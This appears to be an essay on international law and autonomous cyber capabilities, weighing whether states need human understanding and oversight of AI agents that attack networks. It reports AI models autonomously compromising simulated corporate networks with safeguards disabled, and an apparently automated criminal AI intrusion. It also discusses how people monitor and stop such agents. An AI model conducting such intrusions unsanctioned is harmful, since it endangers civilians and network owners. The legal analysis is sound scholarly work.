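# Human Understanding and Oversight of Autonomous Cyber Capabilities in the Lawful Use of Cyber Operations by States

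## Autonomous cyber capabilities and the law that governs them

An autonomous cyber capability is software that carries out a set task through computer networks without a person directing it in real time. A state might use it to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own military networks, or to disable something in an adversary's network. Such software is at least as old as Stuxnet, the worm that came to light in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in 2010, and AI has since made it far more capable. No treaty deals with it specifically. States accept that existing international law applies, but lawyers disagree about what that law requires of the people who launch the software, especially how well they must understand what it will do.

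Some hold that a state cannot lawfully use software whose behaviour its own people do not understand. Others think the law requires only a lawful result, whether a human or a program produced it. A third group would vary the degree of human control with the circumstances, and a fourth would accept responses too fast for anyone to supervise, provided the safeguards before and after them are good enough.

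### What makes software autonomous

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), a book from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, uses a deliberately broad definition under which software is autonomous to the extent that it can perform a task without real-time interaction with an operator. Software can meet this definition without using AI. Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree and can vary between a program's functions, so the same program may search a network unaided but wait for a person's approval before it changes anything.

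Tim McFarland's chapter in the book describes how autonomy works in software. The software holds a representation of its goal, compares it with what it senses of its surroundings, and selects whichever available action will narrow the gap. A thermostat works this way, and so does a firewall, which inspects each piece of traffic at the edge of a network and admits or blocks it according to a list of rules. In practice, people reserve the word "autonomous" for software that works in more complicated surroundings, where nobody can foresee the exact steps it will take.

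The simplest such programs consist of instructions of the form "if X happens, do A; otherwise do B". McFarland imagines a cyber weapon that carries a description of one type of database. If a system on the network matches the description, the program connects to it and damages it; if not, the program keeps searching. The developers choose the targets when they write the description and set the condition for attack, although the program may appear to choose them. The program stores the instruction until a system matches. A person can therefore set every instruction in advance and direct nothing during the operation. McFarland calls this control exercised ahead of time rather than an absence of control.

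McFarland's argument gets harder to apply once the software adapts. Some computer worms rewrite their own code to evade detection while keeping the same function. Machine learning goes further. Developers supply examples of the behaviour they want, and a training process finds rules that reproduce it. Some systems keep learning after launch. McFarland grants that the operator may not have written the rules in force at a given moment, or even know precisely what they are. He still counts this as human control, because people chose the goal and the learning process.

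That is a sound reason for treating the operation as somebody's act, but it explains less well what that person knows. An AI agent built on a large language model (a system that is trained on huge amounts of text and can also write and run code) takes a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. A patient reader could, at least in principle, go through an "if X then A" program and list everything it might do, but nobody can do that for the agent.

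### Understanding, judgement, control and oversight

Both the software's performance and its effects matter to a lawyer. Performance covers what the software detects, selects and does, and how often it errs. Effects are what then happens in the target system, in connected systems and to people. A program can perform exactly as its designers intended and still have effects that nobody expected, for example if the target shares a server with a hospital.

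Suppose a commander wants to use autonomous software to disable the network behind an air-defence radar. Human understanding means knowing enough about the software's performance and likely effects in these circumstances to apply the law. This could include knowing how often the software mistakes a civil air-traffic server for a radar controller, and what depends on that server. Human judgement is a person's evaluation of a legal or factual question, such as whether the expected danger to airliners would be excessive. Human control is the ability to set, limit, change or stop what the software does. Much of it takes the form of operational constraints, which are limits in the software or its orders, such as a list of permitted targets, an expiry date or a condition on which the program aborts. Human oversight is monitoring and review, during the operation or afterwards, by people with the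 power to intervene or correct.

One of these can be present without another. An officer who can stop the software but does not know what it is doing has control without understanding. A commander may exercise careful judgement the day before launch but have no way to act on later doubts.

Militaries can arrange human involvement in several ways. A person may have to approve each action, an arrangement the literature calls "in the loop". This approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears if the person is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A person "on the loop" watches the software as it acts and can halt it. When humans are "out of the loop", they only set the task and constraints before launch. A system may move between these arrangements over its life. According to DefenseScoop, Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber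 adviser, told a conference in August 2026 that a new project was exploring detection agents that respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for involvement that varies with the system and the situation.

### What the software can do now

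In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated programs called cyber reasoning systems. Each system searched its opponents' programs for flaws and wrote code to exploit them, while patching its own programs and defending against attacks. People could not intervene, so the designers had to encode in advance the rules for choosing which flaws to patch, which teams to attack and how to allocate limited computing resources. The winner was a system named Mayhem. Its performance was impressive, though the setting was artificial, and for some years it remained the standard example of autonomous cyber capabilities.

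The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build for mock attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that was small and weakly defended. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

By December the institute had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, although the typical run took much longer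 than the five hours in the headline.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test on the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The models started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. Their goal was to take administrative control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering a password hash, the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password. Given only that objective, they formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

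The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The machines ran automated protection, but no human or AI security team was there to detect and respond to intruders. One Windows defence for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security patches. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

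So the test does not establish that these models could defeat an alert defence ministry. But it does bear on human understanding. AISI had planted no route and had not intended the router fault. The people who set the task had also built the network, yet they could not have written down beforehand how the software would carry out the task. A state attacking a foreign network would usually know less about that network than these people knew about theirs.

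In November, Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported on an AI system used outside the laboratory, which Google's threat analysts call exploit_agent. It succeeded on its own, favoring speed over stealth and leaving conspicuous traces. "Russian-speaking" describes the hackers' language and does not establish that a government was behind them.

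Governments are building such systems too. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) draws on documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command programme that would use AI agents to move through an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets there. Soldiers have done most of this work so far. The command also has a task force making agents for a range of cyber jobs, which DefenseScoop reported include "hunting" inside the US military's own network. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, told reporters that its biggest lesson was the need to determine how much risk to accept from agents, according to Breaking Defense.

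As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a state using an autonomous cyber capability in an armed conflict. This is weak evidence that none has, because states rarely announce their cyber operations and, as Liivoja and Väljataga point out, autonomous cyber capabilities are covert like the rest of the field.

In 2021 the two editors also predicted that offensive software would be the easier legal case, because its makers usually build it for a single operation and lawyers can study the target and the intended effects beforehand. They thought defensive software that reaches into an adversary's network would be harder, because it must identify a threat, trace its source and select a response, possibly without anyone knowing in advance whether the law of armed conflict will apply. They still seem right about defensive software, but their prediction about offensive software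 now needs qualifying because it assumed purpose-built tools, and the models that broke Zero Energy were general-purpose.

### The rules in armed conflict

International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a conflict behave. Its main targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it accepts much of its content as customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do out of a sense of legal obligation.

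Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attack is indiscriminate, and unlawful, if the attacker cannot aim it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

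Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker expects before the attack.

Article 57 of the Protocol also requires precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The same article requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that do not amount to attacks. Precautions and constant care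 are duties of due diligence, so a state must do what it reasonably can to prevent harm but need not guarantee that none will occur.

When a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires a legal review to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

All these duties fall on states and people. Liivoja and Väljataga think the right question is whether people can comply with the law while using the software, rather than whether the software can comply.

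### The rules outside armed conflict

Most cyber operations between states happen in peacetime, when a different set of rules applies. The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, but a state that suffers an armed attack may use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence. The principle of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as how it runs its elections.

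Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Most states that have addressed the question treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break even if it breaks no other, but the United Kingdom has disputed this. If sovereignty is a rule, it is the one that autonomous software is most likely to break by accident. A program that enters a third country's systems and damages them would breach that country's sovereignty even if nobody meant it to go there.

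A state that is the victim of a violation may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, meant to make the wrongdoer stop. They must be proportionate and directed only at the state responsible. They therefore depend on attribution, the legal link by which an act counts as the act of a state. Software that strikes back at the apparent source of an intrusion may hit a country whose computers the real attacker used. Peter Margulies, another contributor to the NATO centre's book, argues that a duty to take precautions also applies to self-defence and countermeasures, though no treaty sets out this duty as Article 57 does for armed conflict.

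### When a cyber operation is an "attack"

Distinction, proportionality and the detailed precautions all apply to attacks. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether offensive or defensive, so defensive software that disables an intruder's machine can be carrying out an attack. But the drafters had explosives in mind, and much of what a cyber operation does causes no physical damage.

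Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), arranges the possible answers from the narrowest to the broadest. The narrowest is that a cyber operation is never an attack, because it involves no violence in itself. Nobody publicly defends this, though Liivoja suspects that some silent states might. The remaining answers all have some support among states, and many go back to *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of the law by a group of international experts. The table applies them to software that enters the network of a port handling military and civilian cargo.

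| A cyber operation is an attack if… | What would have to happen at the port | Support |
|---|---|---|
| people can reasonably expect it to injure, kill, damage or destroy | cranes collide, or a docker gets hurt | all the Tallinn experts |
| it causes a loss of function that requires new physical parts | the port must replace its crane controllers | a majority of the Tallinn experts; Ukraine, together with the test above |
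| it disables the system, even without physical damage | the scheduling software stops until staff reinstall it | a minority of the Tallinn experts |
| it corrupts or destroys data, even if everything still runs | the cargo records disappear | academic writers for years; several states more recently |

The United States uses another test, which Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). Under the Pentagon's manual, the test is whether the effects would count as a use of force by the rules on going to war if physical means had caused them.

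The dispute is partly about the words "attack", "violence" and "object". Liivoja traces it to data becoming enormously valuable, which the drafters in 1977 could hardly have predicted. A new treaty is unrealistic for now, so the law is developing through military guidance, national legislation and states' published legal positions.

Whether an operation counts as an attack determines which duties apply. If stopping a port's scheduling software for three days, with no injuries or ruined equipment, is an attack, the state must first verify that the system is a military objective, weigh the harm to civilians and look for a less damaging way to do it. If it is not an attack, the state must still take constant care to spare civilians and respect special protections, such as those for hospitals, but it could use software it barely understood without breaking the rules on proportionality or verification.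 The classification may also affect legal review, since the Pentagon's manual does not treat every cyber capability as a weapon.

Bobenrieth's panel of experts thought that the use of AI might make no difference here, because every test depends on an operation's consequences and not on the technology behind it. That seems right for classifying an operation after the fact, but less so before launch. The view that all the Tallinn experts shared depends on what harm people can reasonably expect, which is difficult to say when an agent works out its own steps. An agent sent only to copy the port's records might shut down a safety system that blocked it. Its operators would have needed to understand the software fairly well even to know that the law on attacks applied to them.

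## The view that lawful use presupposes human understanding

Dustin Lewis, an international lawyer at Harvard Law School, gives a systematic version of this view in his chapter of the NATO cyber defence centre's 2021 book. He asks what people have to know and do before they can apply any legal rule to autonomous software, and calls the answers preconditions. Most lawyers who write about such software instead ask whether it might break a particular rule, such as proportionality or sovereignty. Lewis sets out eight preconditions for the state that launches the operation. One is that somebody acting for the state must understand how the software performs and what effects it will have.

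### Only people apply the law for a state

Lewis starts from the premise that international law arguably requires humans to apply it and bars states from delegating that work, even in part, to an artificial agent. In support, he cites a 2016 Swiss position paper, which observed that the Geneva Conventions were written with states and individual humans in mind, and the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which persons rather than weapons must comply with the law.

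Few dispute that the duties fall on people, as Kwik and van Engers note in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021). Lewis's premise goes further, but neither of his two authorities rules out a person using software to carry out a duty. Suppose a commander programs an attack to abort if the target appears on a list of hospital servers. The commander has settled the legal question, and the program only checks a list. If the instruction were "abort if the civilian harm would be excessive", the program would have to settle the question itself, which is what Lewis's premise excludes. Eric Talbot Jensen, another contributor to the book, denies that the law requires human judgement at all.

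According to Lewis, these people must achieve a "satisfactory application" of international law. This means applying a binding rule to a particular use of the software in a way that fits the rule's object and purpose, helps people observe it, and helps establish responsibility if somebody breaks it. This requires more than compliance, because a state that launched software blindly might, by luck, harm no civilians without anyone having applied the law to what it did.

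### The eight preconditions in one operation

In a hypothetical war, State A wants to ground State B's fighter aircraft by cutting off their fuel. A's cyber command has an AI agent that can break into a fuel depot's control network and run the pumps until they burn out. Burning out the pumps destroys equipment, so practically any lawyer would call it an attack. The agent receives the goal, a list of network addresses it may access and a 72-hour time limit, and works out the route itself.

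One of the listed addresses belongs to a management server that a private contractor runs for the depot. A's planners do not know that the server is in State C, a neutral state, or that it also controls the pumps of a city's water supply. They also do not know that if the agent finds a single command that reaches every pump the server controls, it will use that command.

A meets Lewis's requirement that people do the legal work, because its commander, operators and lawyer decide whether the depot is a lawful target, rather than the agent.

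Lewis requires one or more of the state's people to sufficiently understand the software's performance and effects in the specific circumstances of its use. They must understand it as part of a "socio-technical system", meaning the arrangement of people, organisations and equipment through which the state acts. They must know what that arrangement depends on, such as the language model behind the agent, the intelligence that produced the address list and the connection used to send a stop order. They must also know the circumstances, which here include the layout of B's network and what else relies on it.

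Lewis then asks for an understanding of how the dependencies and the circumstances interact, which is harder to gain. An address list that was accurate in March may point to a different machine by May. An agent that behaved well on a test server with one customer may behave differently on a server with forty. A's people have learned a fair amount about their agent's performance from many tests, including that it stays within its list, but they do not know what effects its usual behaviour will have on this server.

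The same gap makes it harder to identify the applicable law. A's lawyer knows that A and B are at war and turns to the law of armed conflict. But the agent will take over a machine in C, so the lawyer also needs the rules on neutrality and sovereignty. Nobody can list all the relevant rules without knowing which countries the agent will enter.

Before launch, somebody must assess whether the planned operation would be lawful. It may go ahead only if it passes, and only under the conditions set in that assessment. A's lawyer weighs the advantage of grounding a fighter squadron against the danger to a few depot workers and approves the attack. The lawyer's reasoning is sound, but the operation A is about to carry out is different from the one the lawyer assessed.

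People must also impose any limits the law requires, before and during the operation, and revise them if circumstances materially change. Where the law requires it, someone must be able to monitor, suspend or cancel the operation. A has an address list, an expiry date and an officer who can stop the agent. These are real operational constraints, but none of them deals with water pumps, and the officer is monitoring the depot, not the pumps.

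Lewis wants people to make another assessment after the operation, establishing who did what, under which conditions, and whether the effects matched those they anticipated. A sees that the depot has shut down and records a success, but does not check for damage to the water supply, because nobody expected any.

The remaining preconditions concern responsibility. The state's people must evaluate any suspected violation by asking whether the conduct is attributable to the state, whether it broke an obligation and whether some circumstance makes it lawful. If there was a breach, they must ensure that consequences follow, such as ending the violation and making reparation. In this case, A will not begin that evaluation until it learns that a city has lost its water. Attribution is easy, since A's own military launched the agent. Whether A took the precautions the law requires is much harder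 to determine, because that depends on what its planners could feasibly have found out.

A's people therefore fail at the understanding stage but still complete most of the later steps on paper, so the problem would not show up in a file of legal approvals.

A human hacker working for A might have made the same mistake. Lewis accepts that his preconditions are largely generic and might suit other complex systems, but he thinks autonomous cyber capabilities make them especially important, and the example suggests a reason. A person who reached the management server would probably have seen the names of its other customers and might have stopped to ask. The agent might also stop to ask if its makers had trained or instructed it to, but A's planners would need to know whether they had.

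Lewis gives a shorter list for people outside the operation, such as other states' legal advisers and international judges, and another for prosecutions at the International Criminal Court. Outsiders must be able to discover that an operation took place, link it to a state, find the applicable law, assess whether the state broke it and help hold the state responsible. B's engineers will at first see only broken pumps, which could be the result of an ordinary fault. If the agent has deleted its traces, they may never learn more.

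This part of the argument is too broad if it is meant as a test of lawfulness. States design covert cyber operations, autonomous or not, so that outsiders cannot tell who was behind them. If an operation were unlawful whenever outsiders could not detect or attribute it, much existing state practice would be unlawful for that reason alone, and few states act as if they accept that conclusion.

### What sort of precondition?

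The word "precondition" could mean three things here. The first is that launching software nobody understands breaches international law in itself, even if all goes well. The second, a weaker claim, is that people cannot carry out their other legal duties without understanding the software. The third is that they could carry out those duties without understanding it, but could not show afterwards that they had.

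Lewis's wording does not support the claim that ignorance is itself a breach. He writes repeatedly that people "arguably" need to do these things. He adds that, if his premise is valid, a lack of sufficient understanding "may be preclusive of an element integral to a satisfactory application" of the law. He names no rule that the state would violate through this lack of understanding, and he leaves open whether states will commit to meeting the preconditions in practice. In a later version of the argument, about AI in armed conflict, he refers to "respect" for international law instead of its satisfactory application. He defines the two in almost the same way, so the new wording does not strengthen the claim.

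The more modest claims fit his text better. A satisfactory application has to help people observe the rule, which requires understanding beforehand. It also has to help establish responsibility, so someone must be able to reconstruct the operation.

How far ignorance prevents people from carrying out a duty depends on the duty. Proportionality depends on what the attacker expects. Kwik and van Engers, who write mainly about physical weapons, point out that commanders do not violate this rule merely because a reasonable expectation turns out to be wrong. But commanders must consider the relevant information, including the weapon's characteristics and anything in the surroundings that could affect its reliability. A commander with no idea how the software will behave cannot form a reasonable expectation.

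Failing to do the work that duties of this kind require is itself a breach. Planners who make no serious attempt to verify the target have broken the law by the time they launch, even if the software happens to destroy only fuel pumps. They have breached Article 57, not a separate duty to understand. If A's planners had done everything feasible to find out who else used the management server and still missed the water company, they could have complied with the rule despite their ignorance, provided they knew enough to make a reasonable estimate of the harm.

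Other rules depend on what happens. A does not violate C's sovereignty merely by failing to understand its agent, but if the agent wrecks C's server, A's ignorance is unlikely to be much of a defence. Lewis's argument is therefore strongest for attacks in armed conflict. It is weaker for many peacetime operations, except where the state has to judge proportionality, as it does in self-defence and countermeasures.

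Kwik and van Engers come closer than Lewis to saying that the ignorance is unlawful. They find no explicit ban on opaque AI, meaning AI whose path from input to output people cannot follow. But they think many of the relevant duties are difficult or impossible to fulfil with a fully opaque weapon, so one could argue that a state cannot use it and remain wholly within the law. This argument still relies on other duties, and it concerns full opacity, which probably describes few systems that a military would issue, since testers will normally have learned something about how the software behaves.

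In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, raises a practical difficulty with a stricter rule. He notes that some weapons already carry out parts of the process of finding, identifying and engaging targets autonomously. He predicts that a state fighting for its survival will pursue such technology vigorously, even if some interpretations of the law would prohibit it. His prediction does not settle what the law is, but it suggests that a flat ban on unexplained software would come under heavy pressure in the wars where it mattered most.

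Proving compliance is a separate problem. States have to investigate violations and prevent them from happening again. As Kwik and van Engers observe, both are hard when nobody can tell why a weapon acted as it did, and harder still if the weapon destroys itself on impact. Software that deletes itself after use creates the same difficulty. Yet a state that cannot prove its compliance may still have complied, and an accuser will usually have to produce evidence of a violation, so ignorance could even work in the state's favour. This difficulty is a reason to want a duty to understand, but it does not show that one already exists.

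### Weapons that soldiers could not explain

Soldiers have long used weapons whose workings they could not explain. A pilot may not know how a missile's software turns sensor readings into steering commands, but few would say that firing it is unlawful for that reason. Anyone who holds that lawful use requires human understanding therefore needs to explain why an AI agent should be treated differently.

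Lewis's wording avoids most of this objection because he asks people to understand the software's performance and effects, which they can do without explaining how it works inside. Kwik and van Engers similarly think it unrealistic to expect a commander to trace an algorithm when lives are at stake, and ask instead for a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in that situation. Their example is the American Patriot air-defence system, which brought down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. A later inquiry found that one of the main causes was too little attention to discovering the system's weaknesses during design, which left the operators unaware of them. The operators needed to know when the software was likely to go wrong, but they did not need a theory of how it worked.

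Some philosophers think that people can acquire such knowledge through experience. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) compares soldiers who use opaque AI to dog handlers. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning, but learns its strengths and limits and remains responsible for what it does. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly proposes that an operator gets to know a system much as one gets to know a new colleague. On this account, the operator can develop good judgement about the system even though it remains opaque.

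The comparison is less reassuring for cyber operations. A handler usually works with the same dog for a long time and can see what it is doing. A developer may replace the model behind an AI agent every few months, and the agent works inside a foreign network its operators have never seen. A's officers could learn from experience how their agent performs, perhaps including its tendency to use the command with the widest reach, but they could not learn from it that a city's water pumps shared a server with the depot. Wood recognises a similar limit in targeting systems, where one that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles may take no account of nearby civilians.

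Boothby doubts that good performance in tests can always substitute for an explanation. An AI system may reach the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce a disastrous answer. Linking several AI systems makes this worse, since people may be able to explain each system separately but not what they do in combination. He acknowledges that human decision-makers are fallible too, but thinks people can identify, understand and learn from a human error, whereas with AI they may not find out what went wrong in time, or at all.

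Lewis asks for understanding by "one or more" of the state's people, so a commander need not know everything personally. Boothby likewise thinks commanders may assume that the systems their state issues to them are lawful, within the limits set by the legal review and the operating instructions. When users could not explain their weapons, armies have largely relied on engineers and testers to understand them and on users to follow the manual.

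The arrangement works less well when the important facts concern one network on one day. Suppose an analyst in another of A's agencies had the contractor's customer list, and the agent's developers knew how it chose its commands. Together, they would have known enough to foresee the loss of the city's water. But Lewis requires an understanding of how the software's dependencies and the circumstances interact, and nobody would have had that unless someone had put the two facts together before launch.

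### Noll's claim that the law cannot reach algorithmic warfare

A state could meet Lewis's preconditions, at least for simple operations. But Gregor Noll, an international lawyer whom Lewis cites, sees a difficulty that better information would not remove. "It is not possible to subject algorithmic forms of warfare to the law," he writes in the 2019 book *War and Algorithm*. Gordon's review of the book, *On the Future Perfect of Artificial Intelligence and War* (2021), and Kendall's reply within it, *Law's Ends* (2019), explain his reasoning.

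Noll draws on a monotheistic tradition in which the law is a text that exists outside any person and takes effect when people study it, argue about its meaning and act on it. Most current AI runs on artificial neural networks, which developers train on data. Once trained, a network executes without anyone pausing to consider what a rule requires. Law in Noll's sense therefore cannot extend beyond human consciousness, and Kendall quotes his remark that an autonomous weapon subjected to an outside law would no longer be autonomous.

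Noll also argues that people cannot properly test AI for war before using it. He compares it to a space-based defence against nuclear missiles that the United States once considered, which nobody could test realistically without a space that had all the characteristics of the globe. With AI in war, in his view, people lack time rather than space, because a proper test would require something like a parallel history in which they could watch the technology's effects before committing themselves to it. Since that is impossible, he regards its use as a wager in which parts of the world and its population are at stake.

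The remark about autonomy conflates two meanings of the word. In philosophy, an autonomous being makes its own laws, so one that obeyed somebody else's would not qualify. Autonomous software only has to work without real-time direction, and it can do this within a list of permitted addresses that a lawyer has approved. Software cannot study or interpret a rule, but the law can still govern its use because the law applies to the commander, who can do both and can decide not to launch.

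Noll has a partial answer. As Gordon explains, he thinks contemporary weapons systems mix human and machine properties so thoroughly that nobody can separate them. This is somewhat persuasive when AI also supplies the facts. If one program told A's lawyer which servers were military and another estimated the civilian harm, the lawyer's judgement might amount to little more than accepting their output. But this would be a criticism of how A had organised its operations, and it does not show that the law cannot apply to a program as simple as McFarland's imagined database weapon.

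The argument about testing is also weaker for a single cyber operation than for war as a whole. A state can build a copy of a network and test the software in it repeatedly, much as the UK's AI Security Institute does with its simulated companies. But the real network will have changed by the day of the operation, and the people defending it may react in ways the state did not simulate.

Kendall builds on Noll's reasoning but notes that he describes a Western legal tradition, which seems to leave out other legal orders. She also doubts that bringing autonomous weapons under the law would protect everyone. The modern law of armed conflict took shape while European powers were dividing Africa, and between the world wars "civilians" mostly meant people caught up in European conflicts, not colonised populations. She fears that powerful states could now use such weapons in weaker countries on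 the ground that the local government is "unable or unwilling" to deal with a threat.

Her criticism is also relevant to Lewis's argument, because he judges whether a rule has been applied satisfactorily partly by the rule's object and purpose. A state could understand its software perfectly and meet all eight preconditions while applying a rule that gave little protection to the people whose networks it attacked.

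## The view that the law requires a lawful result, not a human judgement

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor who once advised American commanders in Iraq and the Balkans, thinks nothing in the law of armed conflict supports Lewis's premise that only people may apply international law for a state. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) argues that the debate about human control has distracted lawyers from a more important question, whether a weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. Jensen reads the rules on precautions as prescribing an analysis, and thinks it makes no legal difference whether a person or a program carries it out. He expects that software may one day do this better than people, so he thinks the standard should be the "best application possible" of the law, even if that is not the best "humanly possible".

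The name "lawful result" is convenient but could mislead, because this view requires a properly completed analysis, which usually but not always avoids harm to civilians. Sari (2026) gives a detailed recent version of the view in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He writes about weapons that strike physically, so applying his argument to software extends it. He points out that the negotiators of Additional Protocol I rejected an absolute duty to ensure that every target was military and settled for a duty to do everything feasible to verify it. An attacker does not meet that duty just because the target happens to be military.

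In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, Jensen (2020) also draws on the positions governments took in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. He finds no consensus that a human must select targets, and concludes that the law does not currently require it. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, similarly said in 2019 that human control was a useful means of applying the law's principles but not "an end in itself".

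This second argument proves less than Jensen wants. Disagreement among states is good evidence that the talks have produced no new rule. But it cannot settle what Article 57 has meant since 1977, and a government that thinks the article already reserves these decisions for people is not asking for a new rule. The evidence is even weaker for software, because delegates had deliberately avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, as Liivoja and Väljataga observed in 2021. Jensen's case therefore depends mostly on the text.

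### Article 57, clause by clause

After accidentally cutting off a city's water, State A might build a more ambitious agent for its next attempt to ground State B's fighters. The agent would be ordered to find and disable the networks that supply fuel to B's air force, without a list of addresses, and to comply with Article 57 as it does so. Jensen works through the article in order, leaving out the duty to warn civilians, and finds no insurmountable legal obstacle in any clause, but A's agent would have to do a great deal to comply.

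The article begins with constant care, which "shall be taken" in all military operations. The clause does not specify who must take it. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which Jensen helped write, takes this to require awareness of the situation throughout a cyber operation, not only during preparation. A's agent would have to track how each of its steps might affect civilians, including steps that attack nothing, such as restarting a server to hide in it. Jensen still requires military operators to ensure that the system can exercise constant care.

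The next clause, on verification, does name who must act. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this task into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed the check. A's agent might read a pump controller's configuration files, consider whether the name "Depot 4" is out of date or a decoy, conclude that the fuel goes to fighters rather than airliners, and confirm that its connection leads to that controller.

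The agent would also have to follow the Protocol's rule on doubt, which requires attackers who are unsure to presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object which normally serves civilians is a civilian object. Damian Copeland, an Australian weapons lawyer whom Sari cites, thinks that words such as "doubt" presuppose distinctly human cognition. Sari replies that software complies with the rule if it holds back whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That seems right, as long as the software's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. An agent that reports 95 per cent confidence but is right only 70 per cent of the time would hold back far too rarely.

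The people who plan or decide on an attack must also take all feasible precautions in choosing its means and methods. During the operation, the agent would have to choose a command that stops one pump over one that stops every pump on the server. Jensen discusses this clause briefly because he thinks it applies to autonomous software exactly as it applies to any other weapon.

Proportionality is much harder. Planners and deciders must refrain from deciding to launch an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. To make this judgement for them, the agent would have to estimate how many people might lose heating or transport if it disabled a depot, estimate the value of grounding the aircraft, and then judge whether the harm was excessive in relation to that value. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist whom Jensen quotes, doubts that a system could learn this, because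 it would need precisely labelled examples and the law may have left terms like "excessive" vague on purpose, to leave room for context and expert judgement.

Jensen says it is unclear what future technology will allow, and he does not claim that present systems can overcome the problem. He says a state must satisfy the rule before it fields such a weapon. Sari describes a way to avoid the problem by programming the system to withdraw as soon as it detects a risk to civilians. A's agent could abandon any server with a civilian customer and never have to judge what civilian harm was excessive, but it might seldom attack anything on commercial networks that soldiers and civilians share.

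An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. This clause does not name anyone either, and it does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent. Jensen thinks that every autonomous system needs to be able to stop, whether the evidence comes from outside or the system finds it. He also repeats two American defence analysts' observation that people have used weapons they could not recall since somebody first threw a rock in anger. The comparison does not help A much, because a rock is in the air for a few seconds, while an agent may spend days inside a network. For most of that time, the agent may be the only thing able to detect that a depot has started to supply a hospital's generators. This is probably the best practical reason for building legal checks into the software, whoever the law applies to.

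Finally, if several targets offer a similar military advantage, "the objective to be selected" is the one that would endanger civilians least if attacked. Again, the text does not specify who selects it. Jensen concedes that the choice inherently requires judgement but does not infer that the judgement must be human. The agent might compare the depot with the system that schedules fuel lorries and find that the lorries also serve farms.

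Jensen thinks this clause is a reason to use autonomous systems, since they can collect more information than people and do not get tired or seek revenge. Masahiro Kurosaki, a Japanese scholar whose work Jensen uses, adds that the law cannot demand that soldiers die to protect civilians, whereas a commander can risk a machine. That advantage hardly matters in a cyber operation, because human hackers are usually far from danger. Endurance matters more, since an agent could trace the customers of every server it reached, which a small team on a night shift might not manage.

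### Who plans and who decides

Three of these six duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, takes these words to mean people and thinks they must make the judgements themselves. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it argued that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make context-specific judgements. It added that AI for attacks must be designed to let combatants make these judgements, and it expressly included cyber weapons.

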